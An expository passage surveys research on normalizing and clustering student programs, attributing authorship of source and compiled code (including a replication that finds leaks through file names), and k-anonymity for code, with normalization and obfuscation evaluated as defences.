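Rivers and Koedinger used a normalizer similar to the AST normalizer that merged the while variant with the nested loops. It renames variables, replaces intermediate variables with their values, and puts expressions in a standard order. On a collection of introductory exercises, it reduced the number of distinct student programs by slightly more than half on average. Many of the remaining forms matched only one program, but some of those programs were incorrect, and a normalizer has to keep incorrect programs separate from correct ones.

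OverCode works only with solutions that have passed the tests. It first standardizes their layout and removes comments. Then it runs every solution on the same input and records the sequence of values each variable takes. If variables in two solutions go through the same sequence, such as 1, 5, 25, 125, OverCode gives them the same name. It then groups solutions that consist of the same lines, regardless of order.

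Glassman (2016), in *Clustering and Visualizing Solution Variation in Massive Programming Classes*, gives the results for three exercises from the MIT course:

| Exercise | Accepted solutions | Groups | Largest group | Groups with one solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise a number to a power | 3,875 | 862 | 1,534 | 684 |
| Show the guessed letters of a secret word | 1,118 | 552 | 97 | 452 |
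| Differentiate a polynomial | 1,433 | 1,109 | 22 | 959 |

Many of these groups differ only in phrasing. One solution to the power exercise was in a group by itself because it started from `1.000` instead of `1`, and others were separated because they contained a line that did nothing. The two largest groups differed in whether the solutions used `result = base * result` or `result *= base`. A single rewrite rule merged these two groups and other pairs, reducing the number of groups from 862 to 814.

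Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2018), in *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*, dropped the requirement that the lines be the same. Their tool, Clara, matches two programs if they have the same arrangement of loops and their variables can be paired so that both variables in each pair take the same values in the same order on a set of test inputs. Any stretch of code without loops counts as one block, however many `if` statements it contains.

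Clara sorted 12,973 correct solutions to three exercises into 1,220 groups. For one exercise, again differentiating a polynomial, it sorted 1,472 solutions into 532 groups. That is 36 groups per 100 solutions, compared with 77 for OverCode on a similar collection. In one Clara group, students had written the main calculation in 15 ways and the final `return` in six, so OverCode could split that group into as many as 90 if every combination occurred.

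Neither tool proves that the programs in a group are equivalent. *Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)* (Clune, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2020) presents Zeus, a tool that can prove equivalence for programs in the functional language Standard ML. Zeus takes two programs apart side by side and builds a logical formula that is valid only if they are equivalent. An automatic solver then checks the formula. Zeus is designed to look for similar structure, so it doesn't group quicksort with mergesort, even though both sort correctly.

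In a course at Carnegie Mellon University, 346 correct solutions to an exercise on removing duplicates from a list fell into 29 groups, two of which contained about three quarters of the submissions. Another exercise required students to use quicksort, but the 328 correct solutions still fell into 56 groups. Across all the exercises, Zeus often failed to merge equivalent programs because students had decomposed the problem into different recursive helper functions. It also failed to merge programs when one student treated an input as a base case and another passed it to a further recursive call, or when only one of them used a built-in list function.

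SemCluster has the loosest criterion. For each test input, it calculates how many possible inputs would take the same path through the program. It also counts how often a variable changes from one particular value to another. Each program's counts form a list of numbers, and K-means, a standard clustering method, groups programs whose lists are close together.

| Tool | Two solutions belong together if | Exercises | Correct solutions | Groups |
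| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OverCode (Glassman) | they have the same lines after renaming | 3 | 6,426 | 2,523 |
| Zeus (Clune and colleagues) | its rules prove them equivalent | 12 | 3,668 | 496 |
| Clara (Gulwani and colleagues) | they have the same loops and their variables take the same values | 3 | 12,973 | 1,220 |
| SemCluster (Perry and colleagues) | they have similar paths and changes of value | 17 | 8,989 | 136 |

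The number of groups falls from 39% of the number of solutions at the top of the table to 1.5% at the bottom. But each study used different exercises, and the percentage depends heavily on the exercise. With OverCode, it is 22% for powers and 77% for polynomials. In *Interpretable Clustering of Students’ Solutions*, Effenberger and Pelánek (2021) criticize earlier work based on exact matching because it tested only three or four similar problems, and they doubt that the results generalize.

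Perry and colleagues compared three of the criteria more fairly by applying them to the same submissions. Over all 17 exercises, OverCode produced 1,197 groups, Clara 1,132 and SemCluster 136. For one exercise with 1,033 solutions, they produced 101, 89 and 8. OverCode was written for Python and these submissions were in C, so Perry and colleagues presumably had to adapt it, and its counts may differ from those of the original.

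They also tested the tools on 100 sorting programs from GitHub, which used bubble sort, selection sort, insertion sort or mergesort. OverCode divided them into 51 groups and Clara into 45. SemCluster found four groups, one for each algorithm. Most of the groups from the two stricter tools are therefore variations on the same four algorithms.

However, SemCluster's groups don't always correspond to methods. One exercise, similar to finding a duplicate, asks for the two numbers in a list that are closest together. SemCluster produced four groups of solutions. The programs in two groups sorted the list and compared neighbours, with one group using bubble sort and the other quicksort. The programs in the other two groups compared every pair, and differed in whether they called the absolute-value function or used an `if` to change the sign of negative differences. K-means also requires the number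 of groups to be set in advance, so the totals partly depend on how somebody chose that number.

### How often two people match

The number of groups is a poor guide to how often two people's programs would match, because some groups are much larger than others. For the power exercise, the largest OverCode group contains 40% of the solutions, and two solutions picked at random are in the same group roughly one time in five. For the polynomial exercise, no group has more than 22 members, so a solution matches at most 21 of the other 1,432, and two random solutions match less than 2% of the time.

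Both exercises are only a few lines long and come from the first weeks of the same course, but independent solutions would often become identical for one and almost never for the other. How often they match depends on how many reasonable ways there are to write the function and how many of those differences the tool ignores, not on the undecidability of equivalence.

Longer programs can differ in more ways. In *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010) ran clone detectors, which search software for repeated code, on programs that students had written independently to the same specification. The programs did the same job, but the detectors identified no more than 1% of the duplicated functionality. Clone detectors are good at finding copied code because it usually still resembles the original, but independently written programs have no common original.

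That figure may be low partly because these tools need stretches of similar code above some minimum length. For example, the plagiarism detector JPlag ignores short Python programs, and it could fully process the solutions for only 46 of the 867 exercises that Artser and colleagues used.

A program that is alone in its group doesn't necessarily identify its author, because the person who wrote `1.000` may never do so again. To find out, one would need several programs by each student. The data that Gulwani and colleagues used had no names or even anonymous identifiers, so nobody could use it to check whether students who solved one exercise in an unusual way also did so in the next. Some of the solutions may also come from the same student and so not be independent.

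### Accepted solutions that behave differently

Some of the differences between correct solutions are differences in behaviour. A normalizer has to preserve these, however good it is.

Luxton-Reilly and colleagues print several accepted solutions to an exercise on counting the odd numbers in an array. One counts a number if `values[i] % 2 > 0`, and another if the remainder is not equal to 0. In Java, the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1, so only the second program counts −3 as odd. Both passed, so the tests evidently didn't include a negative odd number.

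The same thing happened with the power exercise. One student's program handles negative exponents by computing the positive power and returning its reciprocal, so it gives 0.04 for 5 to the power −2. The common solution with a `for` loop skips the loop and returns 1. OverCode ran the solutions only on 5.0 to the power 3, where they agree.

In these two examples, somebody could argue that one of the programs is wrong, but other tasks permit more than one answer. One exercise in the study by Clune and colleagues asks for values that make a logical formula true. If several combinations work, the instructions don't specify which to return, so two correct programs can return different ones. Programs that remove duplicates from a list can also differ. Given 1, 2, 1, a program that keeps the first copy of each number returns 1, 2, while one that keeps the last returns 2, 1. Both are correct if the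 instructions don't specify an order.

Solutions also differ in their side effects, as they did with `arr.sort()`. In the array exercise, the 17 solutions that swapped elements reversed the caller's array, while the ones that created a new array left it unchanged.

A tool allowed to change behaviour could remove such differences, but only if it had a specification precise enough to determine which of them don't matter. Existing software often has no such specification.

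### The Rainfall problem

A programmer's choice of structure may reflect what they were taught. The best-known evidence comes from the Rainfall problem, which Elliot Soloway introduced in the 1980s to study how beginners combine several small tasks in one program. In a later version, the program takes a list of daily rainfall measurements and returns the average of the non-negative numbers before the first −999, which marks the end of the data. For the list 4, −1, 8, −999, 10, the answer is 6.

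One solution goes through the list once, skipping negative numbers and keeping a running total and a count. Another first makes a list of only the valid entries, 4 and 8, and then averages it. A third uses one function for the total and another for the count, each of which skips the negative numbers. The arithmetic is nearly the same in all three, so they differ mostly in decomposition.

For *The Recurring Rainfall Problem* (2014), Kathi Fisler gave the exercise to students in introductory courses that used functional languages. Students in earlier studies had mostly learned to program with loops and assignments, and they typically put everything into a single loop. Fisler's students structured their programs in more varied ways, and their choices depended partly on the course. This makes sense because students who have practised filtering lists can easily clean the data first, a step that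 students who have mainly practised loops would have to think of themselves.

The courses differed in language, teaching and students, so the study can't separate their effects. It does suggest that decomposition can carry information about a programmer's background even when names, layout and comments are gone. But everyone who took the same course shares that background, so someone who recognized the structure might be able to guess the author's course, but every student who took it would still be a candidate.

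## When the residue identifies a person

Knowing which course a programmer took may narrow the candidates to a few hundred people. To identify one of them, an investigator needs to find choices that this person makes repeatedly and most of the others do not.

Suppose 100 programmers solve many tasks that can be solved with either a hash set or a sort, and on average they use a hash set 60% of the time. If every programmer chooses independently for each task, with the same 60% chance of using a hash set, two random solutions to the same task differ in method 48% of the time. But an investigator learns nothing about the author from the method, because every programmer is equally likely to choose it.

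Now suppose one of the 100, Ann, uses a hash set 95% of the time, while the others stay at 60%. If an anonymous program contains a hash set, the probability that Ann wrote it rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If ten anonymous programs come from the same person and all of them contain hash sets, the probability is 50%. If one of the ten contains a sort instead, the probability drops to 7%.

Most experiments attribute one program at a time, so a single habit like Ann's is of little use, and the classifier has to combine many. Seven yes-or-no habits have 128 combinations, which could in principle be enough to tell 100 people apart. But each habit would have to divide the group about evenly, everyone would have to stick to their habits, and the habits would have to be unrelated. Real habits don't fully meet these conditions. For example, someone who likes hash sets probably also likes dictionaries,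 which work similarly, so the second habit adds little information.

### Naming authors from machine code

Compilation to machine code removes layout and most names, so any trait that still identifies the author might be a deeper habit. In 2011, Nathan Rosenblum, Xiaojin Zhu and Barton Miller looked for such traits in compiled student homework and programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which thousands of people solved the same tasks. To identify authors, they used the shape of the control flow graph, short sequences of bytes and instructions, and calls to library functions. With 191 candidates, they named the right author 51% of the time.

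Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, reported much higher accuracy. They used nine C++ programs from each of 100 Code Jam contestants, one for each of nine tasks. They trained a classifier on eight tasks, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until they had tested on every task once. A classifier therefore couldn't score well just by recognizing the task.

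They used two disassemblers, which translate machine code back into readable instructions, and a decompiler, whose output they parsed into syntax trees. This gave them about 705,000 measurements, which they cut down to the 53 most useful. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees. It identified the right author 96% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. It was right 83% of the time with 600 candidates, and 89% of the time with 100 candidates and the highest level of optimization.

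They also found that more skilled programmers, meaning those who got further in the contest, were easier to identify. They suggest that programmers develop their own style as they gain experience. Contestants dropped out in every round, so those with nine programs were already a fairly skilled group.

For several years this was the best evidence that style survives compilation. But 35 of the 53 measurements came from ndisasm, a simple disassembler that decodes the whole file as instructions, even though an executable also contains data such as error messages and tables of function names. Caliskan and colleagues knew that ndisasm doesn't separate instructions from data, and reasoned that a statistical classifier might work despite the errors.

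### The replication

In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the original code. The original data were unavailable for privacy reasons, so they applied the same selection rules to Code Jam programs from 2008 to 2020. They found 801 people who had solved the same nine tasks, and could compile the programs of 647. From these they drew random groups of 20, 50 and 100.

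With 100 authors, accuracy was 63% instead of 96%. With 20 authors, it averaged 82% but ranged from 70% to 89% depending on which 20 were in the group. Different authors and tasks may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

The table gives accuracy at GCC's successive levels of optimization.

| Optimization | Caliskan and colleagues, 100 authors | Ali and colleagues, 20 authors | The same 20-author groups, ndisasm limited to code |
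| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| `-O1` | 93% | 81% | 57% |
| `-O2` | 89% | 79% | 54% |
| `-O3` | 89% | 80% | 54% |

Accuracy hardly changes in the third column, which is odd because optimization can restructure a program completely. Ali and colleagues suspected that the classifier was relying on parts of the file that optimization doesn't change. They looked up which measurements had mattered most for each of ten authors, five whom the classifier had identified confidently and five whom it had got wrong. Of these 64 measurements, 33 came from ndisasm, and 29 of those were data that ndisasm had misread as instructions. In one example, ndisasm turns a single stored number into five instructions, including a jump.

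Six of the 29 came from the name of the source file. The compiler stores this name in the executable even when the programmer hasn't asked for debugging information. The files in this collection were named after the task and the contestant's username, so the data already contained the identity that the classifier was supposed to infer from style.

The last column shows what happened when Ali and colleagues ran ndisasm on the code section alone and changed nothing else. Without optimization, accuracy fell by 14 points to 68%. Optimization now made a clear difference too, lowering accuracy to 54%. Guessing among 20 authors would be right 5% of the time, so a good deal of the signal remains.

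But this correction covered only one of the tools. The other disassembler and the decompiler still had access to function names, because the executables contained their symbol tables. These tables also hold the source file names, so the same leak may have continued through them. Ali and colleagues separately tested stripping, which removes the tables, on unoptimized programs and with ndisasm again reading the whole file. Accuracy was 58%. Neither study reports a result for programs that are both optimized and stripped, with every tool limited to code. Accuracy would probably be below 54% in that case, and lower still with 100 authors instead of 20.

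Xiaozhu Meng studied programs with several authors. As Ali and colleagues summarize his work, he collected 831,000 basic blocks from 170 programs compiled at `-O2` and correctly identified who wrote a single block 52% of the time among 282 candidates. This is far above chance and looks like separate support, but a basic block is too small to contain a whole method like sorting or nested loops, so the result can't depend much on algorithms. The 282 people also didn't all write the same thing, so a classifier might do well partly by recognizing what a piece of code is for.

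### Templates, input routines and other confounds

Coding habits could explain the remaining signal more simply than the choice of algorithm. Eight of the 64 leading measurements in the replication involved `scanf`, a library function for reading input. C++ programmers can read numbers with `scanf` or with the stream `cin`, and most stick with one. In the original study, the most useful measurements from the syntax trees included file and stream operations and how variables are initialized. A programmer can change all of these without changing the algorithm.

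Contestants also work against the clock, so many start every program from their own template of macros, input routines and helper functions. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) found that most Code Jam participants copy code from one task to the next, including code the program never uses. When unused code was removed from the test programs, the accuracy of two attribution methods for source code fell by 48%. The compiler discards unused macros, but by default it keeps an unused function that another file could call, so parts of a template can end up in the machine code.

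A template recurs across one person's programs, so it is part of the residue that can identify the author. But it is easy to remove and has nothing to do with how the author thinks about a problem.

Much of the signal that identifies who wrote a contest program remains after its layout is standardized. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* ran programs by 204 contestants through a formatter and expanded all the macros before training, and two attribution methods still reached 90% and 88% accuracy. Horlboge and colleagues have since tested stronger normalizers than a formatter on code by 30 authors.

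Outside contests, the task itself is a confound. If one person writes only chess programs and another only payroll software, a classifier can tell them apart by subject. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that differences in topic can also interfere with recognizing style in ordinary prose. The workplace is another confound. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, point out that a programmer's libraries, naming conventions and development process change over time, and that working on a shared codebase may make people's code harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on someone's code from one job may fail on code from the next, or may have learned to recognize the employer rather than the programmer.

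### Skill, or more code to go on

If experience gives people a more distinctive style, beginners should be hard to identify. Two studies from 2026 found that they are, although skill may not be the reason.

In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to identify programmers from their code and tested it on tasks it had not seen them solve. It was right 71% of the time among the 1,000 most active Code Jam contestants in their data, but only 0.2% of the time among 690 students with fixed assignments and 0.06% among 812 students with open-ended projects. Random guessing would be right 0.14% of the time for the first group of students and 0.12% for the second.

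The two groups differ in much more than skill. The students handed in only three or four programs each on average. When Yemets and Horváth used about ten programs from each contestant, accuracy among 1,000 contestants was 11%. The students also worked from the same instructions and sometimes the same templates, which makes different people's programs more alike.

More code doesn't close the gap, however. In a related benchmark, going from 5 to 13 programs per contestant raised accuracy from 54% to 94%, while going from 5 to 15 files per student raised it only from 4% to 8%. In a comparison with 500 candidates in each group, another type of model reached 89% accuracy for contestants and 8% for students. Eight percent is still 40 times better than chance, so the students were not completely anonymous.

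Students could decide for themselves how to divide up the work in the open-ended projects, which could have revealed deeper habits, but little of that evidence reached the model. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or a few dozen lines, and Yemets and Horváth cut off everything after that. The beginning of a longer file shows little about how the work was divided, and in a contest program it is normally where the template goes. The results are therefore equally consistent with experienced programmers having a more personal style and with experienced contestants simply having better templates.

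*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) gives some idea of which features matter. Horváth measured explicit properties of each program, such as line lengths and the number of loops, and again tested on tasks that were absent from training. Average accuracy was 94% for Kick Start, another Google contest, and 9% for student code. Adding the history of each student project, such as when the student saved changes and how large they were, raised accuracy on student code to 23%. Normalization doesn't affect that history, because it isn't part of the program.

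For one group of 100 students, Horváth removed one set of features at a time. All the features together gave an accuracy of 28.6%.

| Features removed | Accuracy without them |
| --- | --- |
| Project history | 16.3% |
| Layout and lines | 21.7% |
| Loops | 26.7% |
| Functions | 27.2% |
| Conditions | 28.3% |

Of these features, the loop and function counts are the closest to method and decomposition, and removing them hardly affected the classifier's performance. The test may understate their importance, because other features can provide some of the same information. For example, a program with more functions usually has more lines. Counting loops also can't distinguish the sorting version of the duplicate finder from the hash version.

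### Attribution with language models

Larger language models are better at attribution, but it is no clearer what they rely on. Dipongkor and colleagues trained seven models to name a program's author. Nearly all were almost perfect on C++ and Java programs from Code Jam, but they scored between 60% and 74% on short LeetCode solutions by 198 people. The tokens that mattered most to the models were mainly braces, parentheses and keywords such as `int` and `public`. One author stood out for using `int` a lot, another for writing comments.

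One of their examples does concern the choice of algorithm. The task in one LeetCode exercise is to check whether a number is a power of two. One can halve the number repeatedly, which takes a number of steps proportional to its logarithm, or use a bit trick that takes a single step. Most people choose the faster method, and the C++ solutions to this exercise were among those that the models most often attributed to the wrong person. One would expect this if a method that everybody chooses carries no information about who chose it. But the fast solution also fits on one line, which leaves little room for any other kind of style.

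The models correctly attributed 94% of the C# solutions but only 64% of the C++ ones, although C++ had about 30 times as many samples. Dipongkor and colleagues explain that solutions become more alike when many people solve the same problem in the same language. A simpler reason may be that the collection contained fewer than 100 C# programs, presumably by a handful of people, so the language alone would have left few candidates.

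General-purpose language models can do some attribution without special training. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) asked such models whether the same person had written two programs for different tasks, and the best result was about 89% correct. Given one sample from each of 500 C++ programmers on GitHub, the models picked the author of another program correctly about 65% of the time. GitHub users work on different projects, so subject and libraries may have helped. One version of the instructions told the model to look at indentation, names, structure, and recurring algorithms or libraries together, so the accuracy doesn't show which of these identified the author.

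### How to test algorithm-level choices alone

None of these studies separates algorithm-level choices from everything else, and no published experiment seems to do so, though one would not be very hard to design.

Suppose 100 programmers each solve 30 tasks. Each task would need at least two reasonable methods and a time limit generous enough to allow both, or most people would make the same choice, as with the powers of two. Ideally, all 100 would have taken the same courses, because otherwise a classifier could score well by recognizing how each person was taught, as the Rainfall studies suggest.

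The researchers would then replace each program with a short record of its method, main data structure, number of passes over the data, and division into functions. People who don't know the authors could fill in these records by hand, and part of the work could be automated. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) notes that running a program reveals its use of memory and other resources, which can expose deeper algorithmic choices. For example, running times on longer and longer lists would distinguish the nested loops from the hash version. The classifier would get only the records, with no code, names or strings. It would learn from 20 of the tasks and name the authors for the other ten.

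As a control, the researchers would shuffle the records among the 100 people within each task and train the classifier again. Each method would be as popular as before, but no person's choices would recur across tasks except by chance. If accuracy is higher on the real records than on the shuffled ones, some algorithm-level choices are part of the attributable residue. A second classifier, trained on the complete normalized programs, would show how much of the total signal the records account for.

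Horváth's study contains a measure that would help to find out which choices matter. For a feature *f*, it is

*I*(*f*; author) − *I*(*f*; task),

where *I*(*f*; author) is the mutual information between the feature and the author, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive score means that the feature depends more on the person than on the exercise. "Uses a hash set" would score high if some people always used one and others never did. It would score low if everyone used one for the same tasks.

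The score needs the shuffled control too. Horváth's detailed analysis covered 651 programs by 100 students on 7 assignments, or only six or seven programs per student. With samples this small, even a coin tossed for each program would seem to depend on the student, because some students would happen to get mostly heads. Estimating mutual information from simple counts would give a fair coin a score of about a tenth of a bit on data of this size.

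The experiment should also test several anonymous programs by the same person together, because a moderate preference like Ann's becomes informative when there are several programs to compare. Somebody who publishes fifty normalized functions under one pseudonym may be identifiable, even if a single function might not be enough to identify them.

### From attribution to learning

If the experiment succeeds, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can identify people by their choice of algorithms, that would prove the code contains identifying information. A language model trained on the same code without names might still not represent the authors at all, because it only learns to predict the next token.

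Picking up personal habits can help a model predict code somewhat better. If the first function in a file uses a hash set to track values that have already appeared, the next function may well do the same, and a model that picks up this pattern will predict the file better. But it can learn the pattern from that file alone, without connecting the file to anything else the same person wrote.

Such connections are possible without names. Rosenblum and his colleagues also sorted programs into groups by author, using a measure of distance designed to pick out style. The general-purpose models in *I Can Find You in Seconds!* are more direct evidence, since they could compare two people's styles without being trained to do so. However, those models had learned from ordinary code and text, full of names, comments and discussions of programming style, and their training data may have included the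 Code Jam programs themselves. A model trained only on normalized code would have had only the programs, with most of their surface differences removed.

One could test such a model directly. After training it on normalized code without names, researchers would show it one of Ann's programs, also normalized, and measure how well it predicts another program she wrote for a different task. They would then repeat the measurement with someone else's program in place of Ann's first. If the model consistently predicts Ann's second program better after seeing her first than after seeing the other person's, it has learned to recognize and use personal habits. Nobody seems to have tried this on normalized code.

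Even a clear failure to identify authors would settle only part of the question for the proposals to train AI without human models. A model could still learn what all programmers take for granted, such as that users forget their passwords. Attribution can't detect this because it relies on differences between people.

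## Anonymity for code: the k-anonymity theorem and the test of normalization

A classifier's accuracy doesn't fully measure how well an author is hidden. Suppose the police suspect 30 people of writing an anti-censorship tool, and a classifier ranks the real author second. Its top guess is wrong, but the police can investigate the top five. The author is safer if the evidence fits several people equally well. Those people form the author's *anonymity set*.

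In the final version of *I still know it's you!*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024) prove that no tool can guarantee such a set for every program. They then measure how much protection normalization and other defences give in practice.

### k-anonymity for programs

The idea of *k*-anonymity comes from Latanya Sweeney's work on databases. A table of medical records is 5-anonymous if everyone in it shares their postcode, age and other identifying details with at least four others.

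For code, the definition uses the confidences that an attribution method gives the *n* candidates. A program is *k*-anonymous under that method if the true author's confidence equals that of at least *k* − 1 other candidates, and no single candidate has the highest confidence. Suppose the confidences are 0.3 for Ann, Bob and Carol, and 0.1 for Dan. If Ann wrote the program, it is 3-anonymous. If Dan wrote it, it is not 2-anonymous.

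A programmer in hiding normally doesn't know which classifier the police use. Horlboge and colleagues therefore define *universal k-anonymity*, which requires a program to be *k*-anonymous under every possible attribution method. They prove that no procedure can turn every program into an equivalent one with this property.

To prove it, suppose such an anonymizer exists, and Ann and Bob have written equivalent programs. If the two outputs differ, the difference gives an attribution rule. For example, if Ann's duplicate finder still contains a sort after anonymization and Bob's doesn't, the rule is "Ann if there is a sort, otherwise Bob". This rule may be useless for any other program, but the definition covers every rule, so the two outputs must be identical. The anonymizer would therefore have to compute a complete normal form, which no algorithm can do.

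### No program meets the definition

Even identical outputs fail the definition as it stands. Suppose an attribution method ignores the program and always returns 0.4 for Ann, 0.3 for Bob, 0.2 for Carol and 0.1 for Dan. No two candidates ever have the same confidence, so no program is 2-anonymous under this method. Horlboge and colleagues require attribution methods to be at least as accurate as random guessing. This method meets that requirement if the four people have written equally many programs, because it is then right a quarter of the time.

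Universal *k*-anonymity is therefore impossible for every program, even an empty one, for a reason unrelated to computability. The theorem is true, but even a complete normal form wouldn't provide universal *k*-anonymity.

The constant method is harmless because its answer doesn't depend on who wrote the program. The definition is easily repaired by requiring that every attribution method return the same answer whichever member of the group wrote the program. An anonymizer meets this requirement exactly when it turns all the group's programs into the same text, because a given method always returns the same answer for identical texts, and for any two different texts, some method returns different answers. With this definition, the proof works as intended.

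### Which programs have to merge

The proof also assumes that the anonymizer must merge every pair of equivalent programs. Giving anonymity to a group of people who have already written their programs requires much less. Suppose the anonymizer turns Ann's and Bob's duplicate finders into one text, and Carol's and Dan's into another. Each of the four then has an anonymity set of two, although the anonymizer has not merged all the equivalent programs. A lookup table could merge all four.

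Undecidability matters only for a guarantee that also covers programs nobody has written yet. Suppose an anonymizer gives different outputs for two equivalent programs p and q. If Ann writes p and all the other candidates write q, no one else shares her output. To rule this out in every case, the anonymizer would have to give all equivalent programs the same output, even if the goal were an anonymity set of just two among a thousand candidates.

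### Randomness and computing power

The anonymizer in the theorem always gives the same output for the same program. A randomized one could turn a program into many different texts, and the attacker would see only one of them. The author would be perfectly hidden if equivalent programs produced the same texts with the same probabilities.

No computable anonymizer can guarantee this either. Suppose one had at least one possible output in common for any two equivalent programs. We could then confirm that two programs are equivalent by running the anonymizer on both, trying all random choices, until it produced the same text from each. But no method can confirm every case of equivalence, even for programs that always halt.

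Every randomized anonymizer therefore has some pair of equivalent programs with no possible output in common. An attacker who knows both programs can tell which one an output came from by running the anonymizer on each with different random choices until a run produces that output.

The strongest version of the theorem that survives is that for every computable anonymizer, randomized or not, there are two equivalent programs whose anonymized versions an attacker with enough time can always tell apart. But that may take longer than the age of the universe. Against efficient attackers, indistinguishability obfuscation can hide which of two equivalent circuits of the same size was obfuscated.

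Horlboge and colleagues call universal *k*-anonymity in general-purpose languages a dead end for research. They are right about a guarantee that covers all programs and all attackers, but the theorem doesn't prevent a tool from hiding 30 particular people from today's classifiers.

### k-uncertainty

To measure partial protection, Horlboge and colleagues relax the requirement that confidences be equal. Let *N* be the *k* confidences closest to the true author's, including the author's own. A program is *k-uncertain* if

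max(*N*) − min(*N*) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Instead of fixing ε in advance, they calculate an uncertainty score,

*u* = 1 − (max(*N*) − min(*N*)),

which is 1 for an author who is perfectly hidden among *k* people and 0 for one who is fully exposed.

In their example, four candidates have confidences of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and *k* is 3. If the first candidate is the author, *N* consists of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the second is the author, *N* consists of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

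As a rule of thumb, they consider an author protected in practice if the score is above 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.967 for 30 candidates. This rule can be misleading. Suppose a classifier always gives the true author a confidence of 6% and divides the rest equally, so that each of the other 29 gets about 3.2%. The score is then about 0.972, so the author counts as protected even though the classifier picks the right person every time.

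The score also depends heavily on the type of classifier. On unprotected code in the experiment below, with *k* = 5, the two classifiers had similar accuracy, but one averaged an uncertainty score of 0.84 and the other 0.26. The score is therefore more useful for comparing defences against one classifier than for comparing classifiers, and it should be reported with the accuracy.

### Thirty programmers and eight tasks

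For their main experiment, Horlboge and colleagues used 240 C programs from Google Code Jam, in which 30 people had each solved the same eight tasks. Two classifiers learned from the programs for seven tasks and predicted who wrote each program for the eighth. One, published by Aylin Caliskan and others in 2015, is a random forest that uses tokens and syntax trees. The other, published by Mohammed Abuhamad and others in 2018, is a neural network that uses only tokens. Even the "unprotected" programs had a standard layout and no comments or macros.

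The normalizer has 13 rules. It numbers all variables, functions and structures, and replaces redundant type names. It turns `switch` statements into chains of `if` statements, and `a += 2` into `a = a + 2`. Other rules split combined declarations, simplify nested conditions, and standardize braces, parentheses and `return` statements. No rule converts between `for` and `while` loops, so the `while` variant of the nested-loop duplicate finder would stay separate from the original. A compiler's IR would merge far more variants than these rules do.

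The experiment compared normalization with three other defences:

- **Style imitation**, the method from *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, consults the classifier and keeps transforming the program until it names somebody else.
- **Stunnix** is an obfuscator that scrambles names, constants and strings but keeps the program's structure.
- **Tigress** is a much stronger obfuscator. It merges functions and translates them into instructions for an interpreter that it builds into the program.

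A *static attacker* trains the classifier on ordinary code and doesn't know about the defence. An *adaptive attacker* runs the same tool on the candidates' known programs and trains on the results. The table gives the random forest's accuracy first, then the neural network's. Guessing would be right 3% of the time.

| Defence | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69%, 75% | not applicable |
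| Normalization | 20%, 15% | 53%, 53% |
| Style imitation | 12%, 5% | 69%, 56% |
| Stunnix | 37%, 39% | 63%, 50% |
| Tigress | 3%, 3% | 25%, 12% |
| Tigress with known clues removed | not tested | 7%, 6% |

Normalization seems to work well against a static attacker in large part because the classifier has never seen normalized code, not because the normalizer has removed all traces of the author. The right-hand column is the better guide, since anyone who can get the normalizer can become an adaptive attacker.

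However, the two figures of 53% probably understate the effect of normalization. Horlboge and colleagues assumed that the attacker might not notice the normalization, so they trained and tested on both the original and the normalized version of every program, and each 53% is an average over both versions. If accuracy on the originals stayed at 69% and 75%, it was only about 38% and 30% on the normalized programs. That would still be about ten times better than guessing, but well below the figures for Stunnix, which come from obfuscated programs alone. An attacker who knew the code was normalized could train on normalized programs alone and might do better than this estimate.

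Style imitation fooled the static attacker more often than normalization did, but its uncertainty scores were lower (0.91 and 0.81, compared with 0.93 and 0.86). The classifier often chose the wrong person, but its confidence scores still made the real author stand out. Normalization makes the same changes to everyone's code, which brings the candidates closer together.

All these figures are rough because they come from only 30 people and 240 programs. The adaptive attacker's accuracy under normalization had a standard deviation of 7 to 9 percentage points across the eight tasks. The 7% and 6% in the last row mean 17 and 14 correct answers, where guessing would give 8.

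The 2024 version adds 1,284 files by 81 developers on GitHub. The classifiers identified the right developer for 28% and 35% of the unprotected files, compared with about 1% for guessing. Normalization reduced accuracy only slightly, even against a static attacker, while Tigress reduced the adaptive attacker's accuracy to 8% or less. As in other tests on GitHub code, some of the accuracy may come from the files' subject matter.

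### The clues that remained

Horlboge and colleagues then looked for the parts of the code that revealed the authors. For the milder defences, they traced each decision to the lines that contributed most. Tigress's output is unreadable, so there they deleted one piece of the original program at a time, obfuscated the rest, and recorded how far confidence in the true author fell.

They found four groups of clues but did not sort them into surface habits and algorithm-level choices. The last column of the table is an attempt to do so.

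| Clue | Example | Algorithm-level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strings | the format `"%d"` for reading a number | no |
| Included libraries | including `string.h` in every program | rarely |
| Use of library functions | `scanf` for input, `qsort` for sorting | sometimes |
| Program structure | one long function or several short ones | partly |

A C version of the sorting duplicate finder would probably call `qsort`, which reveals its method, while reading the list with `scanf` reveals only a programmer's habit. Program structure includes decomposition as well as the arrangement of conditions and the choice between `for` and `while`.

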